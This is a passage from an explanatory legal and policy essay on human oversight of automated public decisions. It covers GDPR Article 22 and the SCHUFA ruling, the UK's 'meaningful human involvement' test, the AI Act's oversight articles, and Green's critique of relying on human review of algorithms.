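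The ban covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a person usually already makes the final decision in high-stakes public cases, so on a literal reading the ban rarely applies to them. An office could also avoid the ban by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends.

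### When a score is itself the decision

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

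The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court reasoned that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would let companies get around Article 22. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, OQ could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made an automated decision, or from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

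The court relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. It did not investigate lenders' behavior itself. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the argument depended on this finding, because it is otherwise not obvious that a score is a decision. It seems to follow that the same score could be a decision at one bank and only a piece of evidence at another.

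The German court's finding is also a compliance rate, so it does not show how much the score influenced the banks. This limitation matters when the test is applied to a benefits office instead of a bank.

### One housing claim, with the score early or late

Suppose the office scores claims before anyone opens them. As in the earlier triage example, the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, including the tenant's, and reviewers refuse 126 of the flagged ones. That is about 13% of flagged claims, far from "almost all". The tenant would struggle to argue that the score had decided the refusal, even though reviewers refused only flagged claims.

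The flag alone determined who would be investigated. Article 22 covers that choice only if the investigation affects the tenant significantly. Two months without help with the rent might be significant enough, though one extra letter asking for a payslip probably isn't. If the effect is significant, the office would need a law authorising the automated step. On the article's wording, the 9,000 automatic payments are also solely automated decisions with legal effects, but claimants who receive their money have little reason to object.

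Now suppose the caseworker reads the payslips and the lease, records a provisional view, and only then sees a recommendation to refuse. Caseworkers in this office refuse 95 of every 100 claims with that recommendation. If their provisional views show that they would have refused 90 of the 100 anyway, the tool changed only five decisions, even though the refusal rate resembles that of the banks in the SCHUFA case.

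A court that looked only at how often refusal follows the output could catch a late recommendation that had little influence and miss an early score that had a lot. A workflow in which caseworkers record a provisional view before seeing the output would help the office show that people decided, even if it did not improve a single decision. Showing the recommendation late does not prove this by itself, because a caseworker may add little more than a signature if they open the file, see the recommendation and accept it within ten seconds.

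It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the decision. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties: the person, the scoring company and the lender. A benefits office that runs its own model can explain the score itself, so people are less likely to be left without an answer, as OQ was. The risk of evasion is the same, however, because the office could also call its score preparatory.

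The EU may yet amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording in its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) restored that structure and clarified that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. This clarification makes little difference to an office that must rely on a law anyway. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so the changes are not law.

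### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

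The Act also replaced the general ban with conditional permission. An office may automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

These safeguards apply only where meaningful human involvement is missing, so if a regulator accepts a caseworker's brief check as meaningful, the tenant loses the right under data protection law to ask for a more careful one. Benefit claimants can usually appeal under other laws, but not everyone who faces an automated decision can.

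The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, used the word "meaningful" before it appeared in the Act. Its 2020 guidance, which Green quotes, warned that a decision is not exempt from Article 22 just because someone has "rubber-stamped" it. Green finds three elements in such guidance: reviewers should have the authority and competence to override the output, understand how the system works, and weigh its output against all other relevant information. Privacy International's complaint about the IPIC immigration tool partly concerns whether caseworkers' checks are meaningful in this sense.

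Green also reports a warning from the ICO and its European counterparts that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. A very low override rate is a good reason to investigate but a poor test on its own. Planting mistakes in the system's output to see whether reviewers catch them would give a regulator better evidence.

A British tenant could cite the SCHUFA ruling, but UK courts may consider new CJEU judgments without having to follow them. The Act's phrase "in the taking of the decision" arguably directs attention to the last step of the case, where a person is most likely to be present, rather than to a score that arrived weeks earlier.

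### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

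Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand. Training about the bias only partly helped Skitka's students, and Green cites evidence that it persists despite both training and explicit instructions to verify.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, the Act goes further and prescribes part of the workflow, which laws rarely do. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

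Order also matters under Article 6 of the Act, which exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they do not materially influence decisions. The exemption could cover a tool that improves the result of a task a person has already finished, or one that performs a preparatory task. It never covers profiling, so a fraud score for the tenant would remain high-risk. A language model that summarises the file is harder to classify, since its developer could describe the summary as preparatory even though it determines which facts the caseworker reads first.

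| Feature of placement | What the EU and UK rules require |
|---|---|
| Authority to override | Officials must have it for their review to count |
| Competence and training | Required by the AI Act and expected in UK guidance |
| Stage of the case | No stage prescribed, but under SCHUFA an early score can be the decision |
| Order of output and judgement | No general rule on which comes first |
| Effort needed to override | No limit on forms, approvals or deadlines |
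| Workload | No minimum time per case and no maximum caseload |

An office could therefore require a written reason for overrides but not for acceptances, give caseworkers two minutes per file, and show the recommendation before anything else, without clearly breaking any of these rules. A regulator could still use these facts as evidence, but would have to argue each case individually. For example, someone with two minutes per file has little chance to use the authority to override, and the "support" that Article 26 requires might include enough time.

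Article 14 does not apply yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that the Council finally approved in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the first of those dates, a benefits office in the EU has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Article 14 of the AI Act.

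### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human input. All assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that most research contradicts this assumption. People defer to wrong outputs and reject right ones, and explanations can make them trust an output more even when it is mistaken.

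Green also argues that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them. In Green's view, better training could not remove this problem.

Courts can still rely on human oversight, as they did in the case of Eric Loomis. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes how a Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, citing scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool whose maker kept its method secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 because the score had not been the "determinative factor" and judges were free to disagree with it. Green calls this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it has no use if it may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway.

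The Wisconsin court and the CJEU asked similar questions but accepted different evidence. The CJEU relied on what usually happens after a low score, while the Wisconsin court relied on the sentencing judge's own account of one case. People are bad at judging how much algorithmic output influences them, as with the shoppers who underestimated the effect of AI summaries.

Green also objects that oversight rules protect the wrong people. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

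Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency would then publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed it and a democratic process had approved it. *Supervising Automated Decisions* similarly argues that supervision cannot make up for a tool that is unfit for its purpose, and that secret software remains unjustified however closely people supervise it.

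### What each side can show

Green has good evidence against assuming that oversight works. Nine in ten of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But the evidence does not show that officials with a tool always do badly. Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County mostly did not follow faulty scores. In the Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries when screening teams could see a score.

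Many of the studies show that people using an algorithm do worse than the algorithm alone. But an office that cannot lawfully let software decide needs to know whether its officials do better with the tool than without it. Green calls for that evidence in the proposal. Green also names judgement-first as a promising workflow design and wants researchers to test written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides.

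Defenders of oversight can reply that human decisions serve purposes besides accuracy. A tenant can ask a caseworker for reasons, and a tribunal can examine whether those reasons were lawful. The Article 22 rights to human intervention and to contest a decision support this kind of scrutiny, as did the SCHUFA ruling, which gave people like OQ somewhere to direct their questions.

A challenge can also correct mistakes the first official missed. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends refusing 100 claims and caseworkers catch 20 of the mistakes. If 30 of the 80 tenants who are wrongly refused ask for a review and 20 of them succeed, the number of corrected mistakes doubles to 40. The reviewer has an advantage over the first caseworker because the tenant can supply a missing payslip or explain an unusual income. Green's argument that people cannot judge an algorithm's predictions is weaker when those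 people have evidence the algorithm never received.

But 50 of the 80 tenants in this example never ask for a review. Green likewise argues that many people lack the knowledge or means to use the right to human intervention, and that it helps only after the harm has begun. The review is also less independent if the reviewer sees the original score before reaching a view.

Accountability reduced automation bias among the flight-simulator students, but telling Liu and Wu's physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Naming a responsible official can still help a claimant who wants an answer, but it is unfair to the official if the office's deadlines and forms made it impractical to disagree with the algorithm. In the Detroit case, the people with the least control over the system took the blame, which supports Green on this point.

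Green's proposal is less well tested than the practice it would replace. Green argues for prior approval but does not compare agencies that must get it with agencies that don't. An agency could write a superficial justification, and the public could approve it without scrutiny, for much the same reasons that a busy caseworker accepts a recommendation. Approval would also have to cover later updates. US immigration authorities, for example, had used their detention software for five years before they removed its option to recommend release.

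Prior justification and human decisions can be required together, and the AI Act does this with a weak version of prior justification. Article 27 requires most public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe how people will oversee it. They must notify a regulator of the result but need not wait for public approval. A benefits office could complete this assessment by describing its caseworkers' power to override the tool, without stating how often they catch its mistakes.
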